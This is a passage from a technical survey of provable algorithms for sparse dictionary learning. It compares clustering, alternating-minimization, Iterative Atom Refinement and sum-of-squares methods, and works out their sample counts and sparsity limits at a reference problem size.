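Larger groups of samples do not help at this size, because they raise only the m^(2/5) limit, which is not the binding one. With m = 4n and constants at 1, m^(2/5) becomes the smaller term only when n exceeds about 6 × 10¹⁸. Larger groups also take more computation. A random group of neighbors of one sample is unlikely to share a single atom, so the number of groups to try grows like k^(ℓ−2)m. Arora and colleagues give two different sample counts for general ℓ. The clustering term in the summary theorem is (m/k)^(ℓ−1) log m, or about 124 billion for ℓ = 4 and k = 7. The detailed theorem gives (m²/k²) log m + k^(ℓ−2)m log² m, or about 130 million.

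For ℓ = 3, k = 7 and ε = 0.01, the total is about 62 million samples. That figure leaves out one constant that Arora and colleagues specify, the starting error of 1/(100k). Reaching that error takes about 78 billion samples by their bound for averaging. The running time grows like N²n because the algorithm computes an inner product for every pair of samples, and they acknowledge that this may be too slow for large problems.

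They suggest a heuristic that takes less computation. It finds approximate clusters with a truncated power method on the graph and uses them to start K-SVD. In their experiments, this converged faster and succeeded more often than K-SVD alone. *Iterative Atom Refinement* (Christie, Moscoso and colleagues, 2026) does not use the graph. Its method starts from a random direction, averages the N/m samples that have the largest inner products with it, uses the normalized average as the new direction, and repeats. The direction settles on one atom, and random restarts find the others. In tests with 300 atoms in as few as 30 dimensions, the method recovered every atom. But the proof covers only dictionaries with perpendicular atoms, coefficients of 0 and 1, and data that contain every possible support exactly once.

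### How much dependence between atoms the method allows

The main theorem assumes bounded ℓ-wise moments, meaning that for any ℓ atoms, the probability that all are active is at most c^ℓ times the product of their individual probabilities, for some constant c. Atoms therefore need not be active independently. Some may never be active together, since the condition is only an upper bound. Others may be active together somewhat more often than they would be if independent.

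For k = 7 at the reference size, an average atom is active in one sample out of 2,341, and two independent atoms are active together in one out of 5.5 million. With c = 2, the condition allows two atoms to appear together up to four times as often as that. If one atom appeared in half of another's samples, the pair would occur about 1,200 times as often as an independent pair, so the condition still excludes strongly linked pairs.

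Independent component analysis, which recovers A from independent, non-Gaussian coefficients, is stricter on this point. According to Arora and colleagues, its guarantees require the joint probability of every three atoms to equal the product of their individual probabilities exactly when m ≤ n, and of every four in the overcomplete case. However, it does not require sparsity.

If only the three-atom version of the bound holds, two supports can occasionally overlap in many atoms, so some samples wrongly pass the common-neighbor test. A trimming step then removes any sample with too few neighbors in its supposed cluster.

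A second theorem allows more dependence. Pairs of atoms may be active together up to n^γ times as often as chance predicts, for a small γ, and triples up to a factor that grows more slowly than n^(1/4). The nonzero coefficients no longer need mean zero, and their values may depend on each other. Without random signs, Arora and colleagues have to use the worst-case bound on the inner product, so the sparsity limit drops to

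k ≤ c · min(m^(1/4), n^(1/4−γ/2)/√μ).

With γ near zero, these two terms are 11.3 and 8 at the reference size, no lower than the main theorem's 7.7, but the accuracy is worse. The guaranteed error is of order k√μ/n^(1/4−γ/2), which is about 0.6 for k = 5, and more data does not reduce it. The guarantee requires about 14 billion samples for k = 5.

### The second clustering algorithm

Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013), in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, independently arrived at a similar method. They also connect samples with large inner products, but they check each edge differently. For two connected samples, their algorithm collects all common neighbors, divides them into pairs, and counts how many pairs are connected. If the two samples share exactly one atom, nearly all their common neighbors contain it, so nearly all the pairs are connected.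 If they share two atoms, some neighbors contain one and some the other, and at least 1/16 of the pairs are expected to be unconnected. The algorithm accepts the group of common neighbors when more than 61/64 of the pairs are connected, and takes the group's top singular vector as an atom.

This gives an approximate dictionary from order m(log m + log n) samples, about 300,000 at the reference size. When all nonzero coefficients are ±1, a second stage recovers A exactly. It runs a form of the lasso, basis pursuit with a tolerance for error in y, on each sample. If every atom is within 1/(20k) of its true value, each coefficient comes out within 0.45 of the truth, so rounding to −1, 0 or 1 gives its exact value, and least squares then recovers A. Only this second stage requires ±1 coefficients, although Arora and colleagues describe the whole method as limited to them. The clustering allows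 any mean-zero values whose magnitudes lie between two positive constants.

Published accounts disagree about how many active atoms, k, the method can handle. Arora and colleagues put the limit at n^(1/4) or n^(1/6). Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, describe both clustering methods as having similar guarantees for k around √n.

The assumptions in the 2013 paper support the n^(1/4) figure. Agarwal and colleagues require k to be below both a constant times n^(1/4) and (m/1536)^(1/3). For the error to shrink as the problem grows, k must grow more slowly than m^(1/4). Exact recovery requires k of order n^(1/5) and m^(1/6). The proof could not reach sparsity of order √n because it bounds the inner product of samples that share no atom by the worst case, k²μ/√n, and never uses the random signs. Agarwal and colleagues credit Arora and colleagues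 with milder sparsity conditions. The n^(1/6) figure comes from a companion paper, Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2013), *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, which analyzes the stage after clustering.

With constants set to 1, the disagreement hardly matters at the reference size, where n^(1/4) is 8 and √n/ln n is 7.7. At n = 1 million, the two are 32 and 72. The constants that Agarwal and colleagues do state are a bigger problem. Their theorem requires a bound on the squared column-wise error to be below 1/4, but at n = 4,096 the bound's leading term is 0.5 even for a single active atom, so the theorem guarantees nothing at the reference size. Guaranteeing exact recovery with one active atom would require n of about 1.5 billion. The problem is easy with one active atom per sample, so these numbers reflect the limits of the proof more than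 those of the algorithm.

### Why pairwise comparison stops near √n

A shared atom changes the inner product of two samples by 1, whatever the size of the problem. The interference from the other atoms is typically about kμ/√n. At the reference size, this is 0.11 for k = 7, 0.5 for k = 32 and 1 for k = 64. At k = 64 the interference is as large as the signal, so no threshold separates pairs that share an atom from pairs that do not. Collecting more samples does not make any one comparison clearer, because each pair has only one inner product.

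A better dictionary would make little difference. The Welch bound also applies to the average squared inner product between atoms, so the typical interference is at least about 0.87k/√n for any dictionary of the reference size. Perpendicular atoms would remove the interference but require m ≤ n, and even then two random supports would share k²/m atoms on average. Once k passes √m, most pairs of samples share an atom, so an edge in the graph provides very little information.

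When k exceeds √n, each inner product still contains weak evidence, which can be combined across many samples. Novikov and White do this by using the inner products as weights in a covariance matrix, which lets them recover dictionaries with k nearly proportional to n.

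## Alternating minimization and the need for a good start

Arora, Ge and Moitra's algorithm uses clustering to produce a rough dictionary, then refines it by alternating minimization, the same loop of decoding and refitting that MOD and K-SVD use. Alternating minimization works well in practice, but its theoretical guarantees are much more limited. In their textbook, Buchanan and colleagues state only that such methods converge to the correct solution "at least locally". The loop therefore gives a global guarantee only if an efficient algorithm can find a starting dictionary close enough to the true one.

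### Lasso decoding and least squares

In the companion paper to their clustering algorithm, Agarwal and colleagues proved local convergence for a version close to MOD. If Â is the current estimate, each round has three steps:

1. Decode each sample y by the lasso, with Â as the dictionary, to get a coefficient vector x̂.
2. Set the small entries of x̂ to zero.
3. Refit the dictionary to all the samples by least squares and rescale its columns to length one.

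Suppose the column-wise error of Â is at most Δ. If A satisfies RIP, step 1 estimates every coefficient to within 9kΔ. An atom absent from the sample then has an estimated coefficient of at most 9kΔ, so a threshold at that level removes it. The remaining coefficient errors mix a little of the other atoms into each refitted atom, but this contamination spreads thinly over many atoms because the supports are random. Each round multiplies the error bound by 25,050·k³/√n, even for a dictionary with the smallest possible spectral norm (largest singular value), which is √(m/n).

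Convergence requires this factor to be below one half, which limits k to order n^(1/6). The starting error must be at most 1/(2,592k²). At the reference size, n^(1/6) is 4. With the stated constant, n would have to exceed 2.5 billion even for one active atom.

In return, the error at least halves in every round, so recovery is exact in the limit. Every round can use the same set of order m² log m samples. Reusing samples usually breaks this kind of proof, because after the first round the estimate depends on the data. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the effect of every possible coefficient error within the true supports, including errors that depend on the data.

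Their clustering algorithm finds a good enough start when k is at most of order both n^(1/9) and m^(1/8), which are about 2.5 and 3.4 at the reference size. Using Arora, Ge and Moitra's clusters raises this limit to order m^(1/6), or about 5, so the loop's lower limit of 4 then applies.

Experiments suggest that the 1/k² condition is much stricter than necessary. In a simulation with n = 100, m = 200, k = 3 and about 8,000 samples, clustering left an error of 0.56, measured as the sine of the largest angle between an atom and its estimate. This error was about 13,000 times what the theorem permits, but five rounds of alternating minimization still reduced it to 10⁻⁶.

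### Descent on an unknown convex function

In *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) wanted to explain why the heuristics were faster and more accurate than the algorithms with guarantees, and needed fewer samples. The total squared reconstruction error, Σ‖y − Âx̂‖², is not convex when both the dictionary  and the coefficients x̂ can vary. If the coefficients were fixed at their true values, the error would be a convex function of Â, and gradient descent would lead to its only minimum, the true dictionary. The algorithm cannot compute this function because the true coefficients are unknown, but it can still approach the minimum if each step points roughly toward it.

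To make this precise, let z be the current estimate of one atom and z* the atom itself. The learner computes some direction g and moves to z′ = z − ηg, where η is the step size. Arora and colleagues call g (α, β, ε)-correlated with z* if

⟨g, z − z*⟩ ≥ α‖z − z*‖² + β‖g‖² − ε.

The α term requires g to point away from the target, so that subtracting it moves z closer. The β term limits the length of g, which prevents overshooting. The number ε allows for a systematic error, or bias. The gradient of a smooth, strongly convex function satisfies the condition with ε = 0.

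The contraction proof takes one line. For η ≤ 2β,

‖z′ − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2η⟨g, z − z*⟩ + η²‖g‖² ≤ (1 − 2αη)‖z − z*‖² + 2ηε.

Substituting the condition into the middle term leaves −η(2β − η)‖g‖², which is never positive, so we can drop it. Each step therefore shrinks the squared error by a constant factor and adds a small amount. After s steps, the squared error is at most (1 − 2αη)ˢ times its initial value, plus ε/α.

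The condition restricts only the direction of the step, not the shape of any objective, so the learner can use a crude decoder as long as the resulting direction satisfies it. Lasso decoding is hard to analyze when the dictionary contains errors, partly because the Lasso solution has no explicit formula.

### The neurally plausible rule

The main algorithm of Arora and colleagues decodes with one matrix multiplication and a threshold. It assumes that nonzero coefficients have random signs, variance one and magnitude at least C. For each fresh batch of samples it does the following:

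1. Compute Âᵀy for each sample, keep the entries of magnitude at least C/2, and set the rest to zero. This gives x̂.
2. Add to each column âᵢ the average of sign(x̂ᵢ)·(y − Âx̂) over the batch, multiplied by η.

A simple neural network could carry out both steps. The connections between its n input units and m output units would store the entries of Â, and each connection would change according to the residual at one end and the sign of the activity at the other. The update is "neurally plausible" in the sense that it uses only information available at the two ends of the connection. The network also resembles an autoencoder with one hidden layer.

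The threshold works because ⟨âᵢ, y⟩ is close to xᵢ when âᵢ is close to aᵢ. The other active atoms contribute a sum of terms with random signs. Incoherence limits the part of this sum due to the true atoms, and a good start limits the part due to the error in âᵢ. With high probability, no entry crosses the threshold by mistake, so x̂ has the correct support and signs.

The theorem requires a starting column-wise error of at most a small constant times 1/log n and allows k up to order √n/(μ log n). At the reference size, with constants set to 1, these limits are a starting error of 0.12 and 7 active atoms. The difference from Agarwal and colleagues' condition grows with k, since 1/log n does not depend on k.

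The start must also satisfy a second condition, that the spectral norm of Â − A is at most twice that of A. This prevents the errors of many columns from pointing in the same direction. At the reference size, if every column were off by 0.12 in the same direction, Â − A would have a spectral norm of about 15, while twice the norm of A could be as low as 4. The proof also has to show that this condition still holds after every update.

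### The floor and how to remove it

The rule does not converge exactly to A. Suppose Â already equals A and a sample has two active atoms, with ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ = 1/64 and both coefficients equal to 1. Each inner product includes a contribution of 1/64 from the other atom, so both decoded coefficients are 1 + 1/64 and the residual is −(aᵢ + aⱼ)/64. If xⱼ is −1 instead, the residual is (aᵢ − aⱼ)/64. The average over the two cases is −aⱼ/64, so the random signs do not cancel the error, and the update pushes âᵢ slightly away from aⱼ whenever the two atoms appear together.

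Across all the other atoms, the bias adds up to order k/n, which is the floor on the column-wise error with unlimited data. With order mk samples per step, the error is guaranteed to fall only to the higher level of order √(k/n).

For k = 7 at the reference size, √(k/n) is 0.041. The table below applies the contraction bound from a start of 0.12, assuming for illustration that each step removes 40% of the squared error before adding the bias.

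| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bound with a floor of 0.041 | 0.120 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.067 | 0.052 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| Error bound with no bias | 0.120 | 0.093 | 0.072 | 0.056 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 0.0007 |

Arora and colleagues also give a variant that nearly achieves the result in the second row. When it updates column i, it first replaces every other column of the decoding matrix with its component perpendicular to âᵢ. As âᵢ approaches aᵢ, atom i's contribution to the other decoded coefficients therefore goes to zero, and the bias vanishes with the error. The error falls below every fixed power of 1/n, but the theorem gives a vaguer sample bound, stating only that it is polynomial.

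Rambhatla, Li and Haupt (2019), in *NOODL*, remove the bias by improving the decoder instead. Their algorithm starts from the same thresholded x̂ and then repeats the step

x̂ ← threshold(x̂ − η′Âᵀ(Âx̂ − y)),

where η′ is a second step size. Each repetition subtracts some of the interference that the first threshold left behind. In the end, the coefficient error depends only on the dictionary error, and both shrink to zero together. The conditions on k and the start are the same as before, but each step needs order mk² samples. At the reference size with k = 7, that is about 800,000, compared with 115,000 for mk. (Both figures leave out logarithmic factors.)

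In the NOODL paper's simulations with n = 1,000 and m = 1,500, both of Arora and colleagues' rules, including the one with negligible bias in theory, stalled at a significant error for k = 10, 20 and 50. NOODL kept converging, even at k = 100. Here √n is about 32 and √n/ln n is about 4.6, so the proven limit on k is probably far from the true one. Arora and colleagues had earlier reported that alternating minimization does not appear to work much beyond their limit in practice either.

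### Finding a start by reweighting pairs of samples

Practitioners usually start with a dictionary of random vectors or samples. Arora and colleagues note that this often works but say they do not know how to analyze it. Their method finds atoms from pairs of samples.

Take two samples u and v that share only atom i, with coefficients s and t. If a fresh sample y also contains atom i, then ⟨y, u⟩ is about xᵢs and ⟨y, v⟩ is about xᵢt, apart from interference. Their product is about xᵢ²st, which no longer depends on the sign of xᵢ. So every sample that contains atom i gets a large weight of the same sign. A sample that shares an atom with only u or only v typically gets a small weight, because one of its two inner products is only interference. The weighted average

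M = average of ⟨y, u⟩⟨y, v⟩yyᵀ

is therefore close to a multiple of aᵢaᵢᵀ, and its top singular vector is close to aᵢ up to sign.

The singular values also show whether u and v share exactly one atom. M has no large singular value if they share none, and two large ones if they share two. The algorithm keeps the top singular vector only when the first singular value is at least of order k/m and the second is smaller by more than a logarithmic factor. It discards vectors within 1/log m of one it already has, and continues with new pairs until it has m atoms. A final projection enforces the spectral-norm condition. The same procedure can be used when m is unknown.

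The output is within order 1/log n of A, as close as the update rule needs its starting point to be. Together, the initialization and the update rule are guaranteed to recover A without a prior estimate. The initialization takes order mk samples, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the first clustering stage needed (m²/k²) log m, about 53 million for k = 7 at the reference size. Clustering needs more samples because it must find many common neighbors for each group of three samples. Reweighting reuses every sample for every pair, so it needs each atom to appear only about k² times, up to logarithmic factors.

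Arora and colleagues state the combined result for k up to order √n/(μ log n), but their detailed initialization theorem is more restrictive, with log³ n in place of log n. With constants set to 1, this stricter limit is below one active atom until n reaches about 24 million. The theorems as stated therefore support the √n scaling of the global guarantee, but not the 7 active atoms at the reference size.

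Running time is another obstacle. Most random pairs share no atom, although checking ⟨u, v⟩ first would screen out most of those with little computation. Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2017), in *A Provable Approach for Double-Sparse Coding*, give the running time as order mn²N and call it unrealistic for large m and n. They reduce it to order mnN for dictionaries whose atoms are sparse in a known basis. When each atom has only r nonzero entries, the algorithm can locate them from the diagonal of M and then work with an r × r matrix instead of an n × n one.

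### A random start that did not hold up

*Alternating minimization for dictionary learning* (Chatterji and Bartlett, 2017) assumes that the start is already close to the true dictionary. The paper originally claimed a proof of convergence from a random start, which would have made a good start unnecessary, but Chatterji and Bartlett withdrew that claim and added the assumption in a 2019 correction. The NOODL paper by Rambhatla and colleagues, which appeared six months before the correction, describes the result as covering random starts.

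The corrected theorem relaxes other conditions. It limits the largest entry of A instead of the spectral norm, so m can be any polynomial in n. Chatterji and Bartlett decode with a convex program designed to tolerate errors in the dictionary, which removes the logarithm from the sparsity limit, allowing k up to order √n. The largest error in any entry shrinks by a factor of 7/8 in each round.

Their constants are severe, however. Even in the most favorable case, no entry of A may exceed 1/(2,000k) in size, and the start must match every entry to within half that bound. But a column of length one must have an entry of size at least 1/√n, so for k = 2, n must be at least 16 million.

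### Larger regions of convergence

Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, allow a much less accurate start. They analyze MOD and online dictionary learning (ODL), a close relative of K-SVD, using thresholding to decode in both. Both methods converge from a column-wise error of order 1/log m, for k up to order n/log m when the atoms are equally common and spread evenly over all directions. At the reference size, this limit on k is about 420 active atoms, compared with 4 in Agarwal and colleagues' analysis of a MOD-type method.

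Convergence is also possible from much farther away, even near √2, the distance between perpendicular unit vectors. Each estimated atom's inner product with its corresponding true atom must exceed its inner products with all the other true atoms by a factor of order log m. At the reference size, an estimate with a cosine of only 0.5 to its own atom, a distance of 1, could meet this condition if its cosine to every other atom were below about 0.05.

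A random start almost never meets this condition. A random vector has a cosine of at most about 0.07 with any of the 16,384 atoms, and several atoms come close to that maximum, so the vector isn't clearly closest to any one atom. Some condition of this kind also seems unavoidable for overcomplete dictionaries, since Ruetz and Schnass point out that one can construct incoherent starting dictionaries from which both MOD and ODL converge to a wrong local minimum.

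For random supports, the update tolerates many more active atoms than the initialization does. Arora and colleagues had noticed that thresholding recovers uniformly random supports for k up to order n/log n. Their worst-case analysis of each support only covers k up to about √n, and pairwise reweighting has the same limit. Extending the global guarantee to denser coefficients therefore requires a better initialization method.

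Ruetz and Schnass also allow some atoms to be much more common than others, and they describe their theorem as the first in dictionary learning to do so. Each atom has its own probability of being active, and every sample has exactly k active atoms. This matters for real data, since natural images contain more low frequencies than high ones. The number of fresh samples each round needs depends on the rarest atom. If that atom is active with probability π, the number is of order log m/π³ for a fixed accuracy, so making that atom ten times rarer raises the requirement a thousandfold. Ruetz and Schnass expect the true exponent to be 3/2, which would make the increase about 32-fold.

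As in the earlier theorems, the constants matter. Ruetz and Schnass bound their main constant by 42. At that value, with k = 7 and coefficients of ±1, the theorem would require the largest inner product between atoms at the reference size to be below about 0.00015. By the Welch bound, it is at least 0.0135 for any dictionary of that size, so the theorem would not apply. The results describe how the region of convergence grows, but they do not guarantee that a run at this size converges.

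### Iterative Atom Refinement

Christie and colleagues made the newest attempt to explain why random starts can work. Their Iterative Atom Refinement (IAR), a simplified model of a MOD variant that had worked from random starts, follows one atom at a time. Each step replaces the current direction with the normalized average of the N/m samples that match it best.

Their proof tracks the selection frequency of each atom, the share of selected samples that contain it. Suppose the current direction has a larger inner product with atom 1 than with atom 2. If a selected sample contains atom 2 but not atom 1, swapping atom 2 for atom 1 gives another sample in the data, because the data contain every possible support exactly once and all nonzero coefficients are 1. The new sample's inner product with the direction is at least as large, so the algorithm selects it too. Atom 1 is therefore at least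 as frequent among the selected samples as atom 2.

When the atoms are orthonormal, the inner products of the next direction with the atoms are proportional to these frequencies, so the ranking of the atoms never changes. Christie and colleagues call this the monotonicity principle.

A fixed ranking alone would allow the leading atom to stay barely ahead forever. The proof shows that it pulls away in three steps, with high probability for fixed k and large enough m:

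1. After the first selection, the leading atom is ahead of the second by a constant factor, and all but a fixed number of atoms are far behind.
2. A sample without the leading atom can now compete only if it contains at least two of the other front-runners. Few samples do, so all but a fraction of order 1/m of the selected samples contain the leading atom.
3. The inner products are now near 1 for samples with that atom and near 0 for the rest, so every selected sample contains it.

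The resulting direction still differs from the atom, because coefficients of 0 and 1 do not cancel in the average. With m = 300 and k = 3, its cosine with the atom settled at 0.9876. But it ranks every sample that contains the atom above every sample that does not, which reveals one row of the coefficient matrix exactly. Once restarts have found every row, least squares gives A exactly.

Each restart finds a random atom, so finding all of them is the coupon collector's problem. For m atoms, the chance of missing at least one after m(log m + t) restarts is at most e^(−t). With 16,384 atoms and t = 3, this comes to about 208,000 restarts.

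The assumptions are much narrower than those of the other theorems in this section. Orthonormal atoms require m ≤ n, so the proof covers no overcomplete dictionary. A linear change of coordinates can make any linearly independent atoms orthonormal, but more than n atoms in n dimensions are never linearly independent. The proof also requires a data set with every possible support, which for m = 100 and k = 5 means 75,287,520 samples. The swap argument needs all of these supports because an ordinary random sample would usually lack the swapped one.

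The evidence beyond these assumptions is numerical. With m = 500 atoms, k = 3 and 1% of the full data (about 207,000 samples), IAR found every atom after 3,235 restarts, close to m ln m = 3,107. In the overcomplete tests, it still recovered the full dictionary when the largest inner product between two atoms reached 0.70, a case that no incoherence theorem in this section would cover.

Christie and colleagues also compared IAR with MOD on 25,000 samples from an orthonormal dictionary, with m = 500 and k = 5. From a random start, standard MOD failed completely when it ran its ℓ₁-based decoder to convergence before each dictionary update. With only one decoding step per update, it recovered 85% to 95% of the atoms, and combining five random starts by clustering recovered all 500. IAR also found all 500 and ran more than ten times faster, but its atoms had a cosine of about 0.965 with the true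 ones, which corresponds to a column-wise error of about 0.26. MOD may fail because full decoding fits the coefficients closely to a wrong dictionary, while a single step preserves small initial biases that later updates can amplify. Nobody has proved this explanation for MOD, or that IAR recovers an overcomplete dictionary.

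## Sum-of-squares algorithms for denser coefficients

Comparing samples in pairs stops working near k = √n. Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, overcame this limit by examining one direction at a time across all the samples. If a unit vector u is an atom, ⟨y, u⟩ is large in the few samples that contain the atom and small in the rest. In most other directions it is moderate in every sample. The average of ⟨y, u⟩^d, for an even power d of at least 4, gives more weight to rare large values, so it is highest near the atoms, and the main difficulty is finding these peaks.

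### A polynomial that peaks at the atoms

Take d = 4. Since ⟨y, u⟩ = Σ xᵢ⟨aᵢ, u⟩, the fourth power expands into products of four coefficients. Random signs cancel every product in which some coefficient appears an odd number of times. If the coefficients are scaled so that E[xᵢ⁴] = 1, this leaves

E⟨y, u⟩⁴ = Σᵢ ⟨aᵢ, u⟩⁴ + 3 Σ_{i≠j} E[xᵢ²xⱼ²]⟨aᵢ, u⟩²⟨aⱼ, u⟩².

The first sum is the target. It depends only on the dictionary and is at least 1 at every atom. The second sum is an error caused by atoms that are active together. If each atom is active independently with probability τ, and all nonzero coefficients have the same magnitude, then E[xᵢ²xⱼ²] = τ. If, in addition, AAᵀ is at most σ times the identity, meaning that Σ⟨aᵢ, u⟩² ≤ σ for every unit vector u, then the error is at most 3τσ². The smallest possible σ is m/n, which occurs when the atoms are spread evenly over all directions. At the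 reference size with σ = 4 and k = 64, where pairwise comparison fails, the error is at most 0.19, well below the peak height of 1.

In an overcomplete dictionary, the fourth power does not separate atoms from other directions sharply enough. If no atom has a squared cosine above 1 − ε with u, then

Σ ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^d ≤ σ(1 − ε)^((d−2)/2).

This drops below 1 only when d reaches about 2(ln σ)/ε. For σ = 4 and ε = 0.1 (a column-wise error of 0.32), d has to be 30.

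The second sum is a property of the distribution, so more samples do not shrink it. When the coefficients are independent and the atoms are evenly spread, it equals a constant minus a small multiple of the target, so the peaks stay where they are. Independent component analysis relies on this kind of structure. But if some pairs of atoms occur together more often than others, by unknown amounts, the error it introduces varies with u in an unknown way.

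At a random u, the target at the reference size is only about 0.003, while the error can be up to 60 times larger. A local search that starts there follows the slopes of the error and can stop at a peak that has nothing to do with an atom. Barak and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that anyone could prove a comparable result for local search. The highest peaks are still informative, since only the target can reach 1. Recovering the atoms from such a distorted polynomial is an instance of noisy tensor decomposition. (A tensor is an array of numbers with several indices, and the coefficients of a degree-d polynomial form one with d indices.)

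### The sum-of-squares method

Maximizing a degree-4 polynomial over unit vectors is NP-hard in general. The sum-of-squares hierarchy, which Naum Shor, Pablo Parrilo, Yurii Nesterov and Jean Lasserre developed between 1987 and 2001, replaces this problem with a sequence of easier ones.

Maximizing the polynomial P over unit vectors u gives the same value as maximizing the average of P over probability distributions on unit vectors. This average is a weighted sum of moments, which are averages of monomials such as u₁²u₂², so the objective is linear in the moments. But there is no efficient test for whether a list of numbers consists of the moments of some distribution. The hierarchy therefore requires only that the average of a square not be negative, a necessary condition that is easy to check.

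A degree-ℓ pseudo-distribution is a linear rule Ẽ that assigns a number to every polynomial of degree at most ℓ, with Ẽ[1] = 1 and Ẽ[q²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial q of degree at most ℓ/2. A pseudo-distribution over unit vectors must also satisfy Ẽ[(‖u‖² − 1)q] = 0 for every polynomial q of degree at most ℓ − 2.

These values form a matrix M whose rows and columns correspond to the monomials of degree at most ℓ/2. Each entry is the pseudo-average of the product of its row and column monomials. If c lists the coefficients of q, then Ẽ[q²] = cᵀMc, so the condition on squares means that M has no negative eigenvalues. Maximizing a linear function of M subject to this condition and linear equations is a semidefinite program. Standard methods solve it in time polynomial in the size of the matrix, which here is time n^(O(ℓ)).

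A pseudo-distribution need not correspond to any real distribution. For example, if u₁, u₂ and u₃ are each +1 or −1, at least two of them must agree, so u₁u₂ + u₂u₃ + u₁u₃ is at least −1. At degree 2, however, a pseudo-distribution can give each of the three products a pseudo-expectation of −1/2, for a total of −3/2, because the matrix with ones on the diagonal and −1/2 elsewhere has no negative eigenvalue. This is impossible at degree 4. Let s = 1 + u₁u₂ + u₂u₃ + u₁u₃. Since each variable squares to 1, multiplying out s² gives s = s²/4. Every degree-4 pseudo-distribution therefore satisfies Ẽ[s] = Ẽ[s²]/4 ≥ 0, so the pseudo-expectations of the three products sum to at least −1.

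The identity s = s²/4 is a sum-of-squares proof of degree 4. In general, such a proof establishes an inequality by writing the difference between its two sides as a sum of squares, plus terms that vanish under the constraints. A proof of degree ℓ certifies the inequality for every degree-ℓ pseudo-distribution as well as for every real distribution. This suggests designing algorithms by analyzing a procedure as if the solver had returned a real distribution over good solutions, then checking that each step of the analysis has a low-degree sum-of-squares proof.

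### Reading off an atom

The basic algorithm of Barak and colleagues has four steps:

1. Estimate P(u), the average of ⟨y, u⟩^d, from the samples.
2. Solve a semidefinite program for the pseudo-distribution over unit vectors with the largest Ẽ[P].
3. Draw t random Gaussian vectors v₁, ..., v_t, with t of order log n, and let W(u) be the product of all the ⟨vⱼ, u⟩.
4. Output the top eigenvector of the matrix Ẽ[W(u)²uuᵀ].

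Suppose first that step 2 returns a real distribution. It must be concentrated near the atoms and their negatives, because P is close to 1 only there. In the hardest case, it is spread equally over all of them, so its mean is zero and its second moment AAᵀ/m does not single out any atom. After reweighting by W², the matrix in step 4 is (1/m) Σ W(aᵢ)²aᵢaᵢᵀ. If one weight far exceeds the sum of the others, the top eigenvector is close to the corresponding atom.

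The random vectors rarely achieve this. Each ⟨vⱼ, a₁⟩ exceeds 2 in absolute value with probability 4.6%. If all t do, a₁ has weight at least 4^t, while the other weights average about 1. At the reference size, t = 10 gives a₁ a weight of over a million, while the other weights total about 16,000. The probability of this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, but it falls only as a power of m, so a polynomial number of attempts is enough. To find the other atoms, the algorithm adds the constraint that u must not be too close to any vector already found, and solves again.

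The solver actually returns a pseudo-distribution, so each inequality in this argument needs a sum-of-squares proof. One inequality involves the largest ⟨aᵢ, u⟩², which is not a polynomial. The proof replaces this maximum with a sum of powers of order log m, which approximates it closely enough. It can then use elementary facts such as xy ≤ x²/2 + y²/2, whose sides differ by (x − y)²/2.

Both the random product W² and the sum of high powers raise the degree ℓ to order log n. The program then takes time n^(O(log n)), which is quasipolynomial (faster than exponential but slower than any polynomial). When the coefficients are sparser, the algorithm can use a few of the samples in place of the random vectors. If these samples all contain atom 1, each reduces the relative weight of the other atoms by a factor of about τ, whereas a Gaussian vector reduces it only by a constant factor. About (log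 m)/log(1/τ) samples are then enough. At the reference size, this is two samples for k = 64 and four for k = 1,024. The pair reweighting that Arora and colleagues used a year later works similarly, but averages over real samples.

### What the coefficients have to satisfy

The dictionary only has to satisfy the bound σ on AAᵀ. It does not have to be incoherent, and two atoms may even be nearly parallel. The algorithm succeeds if every atom has squared cosine at least 1 − ε with some output vector, and every output vector has squared cosine at least 1 − ε with some atom. The matching need not be one to one, so a single output vector can represent two nearly parallel atoms.

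The assumptions on the coefficients are more substantial. A distribution is (d, τ)-nice if E[xᵢ^d] = 1 for every atom and the following two conditions hold:

- E[xᵢ^(d/2)xⱼ^(d/2)] ≤ τ for any two different atoms.
- Every product of coefficients of degree up to d has mean zero, unless each coefficient appears in it an even number of times.

(A mild further condition stops extremely rare events from dominating the averages.)

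In the Bernoulli-Gaussian model with activation probability θ, the first condition holds with τ = θ. Here xᵢ = bᵢzᵢ, where bᵢ is 0 or 1 and zᵢ is Gaussian, scaled so that E[zᵢ^d] = 1/θ. Then E[xᵢ^d] = θ · 1/θ = 1. Two atoms are both active with probability θ², and E[zᵢ^(d/2)zⱼ^(d/2)] is at most 1/θ, so E[xᵢ^(d/2)xⱼ^(d/2)] is at most θ² · 1/θ = θ. The second condition holds because the Gaussian values are independent and symmetric. For example, x₁³x₂ has mean zero because z₂ does.

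The conditions exclude some kinds of dependence between coefficients. If two atoms with Gaussian coefficients are always active together, the data determine them only up to a rotation, and for d = 4 the first condition fails for every τ below 1/3. If the coefficients of two atoms tend to have the same sign when both are active, E[x₁³x₂] is positive and the second condition fails.

The coefficients can be moderately dependent. If they have equal magnitude and random signs, τ only has to bound the probability that one atom is active given that another is. At the reference size with k = 7, τ = 0.01 would let some pairs occur together 23 times as often as they would if atoms were active independently. Because niceness restricts averages and doesn't require exact zeros, Barak and colleagues can treat small noise as part of x.

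### The guarantee and its exponent

For any fixed ε, σ and δ > 0, the algorithm runs in polynomial time when τ = n^(−δ), and its output is correct to within ε with probability at least 0.9. When m is proportional to n, this corresponds to k of order n^(1−δ), which can be far above √n. If τ is a small enough constant, so that a fixed fraction of the atoms can be active, the algorithm runs in quasipolynomial time.

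The running time is polynomial but has a large exponent. It is n raised to the power ℓ · (1/ε)^(O(1)), where ℓ is of order (log σ)/ε + (log m)/log(1/τ). The second term is about 1/δ, so denser coefficients raise the exponent gradually, but a smaller target error raises it much faster. The table shows the exponent of n at the reference size with σ = 4 and all constants set to 1, including the unspecified power of 1/ε.

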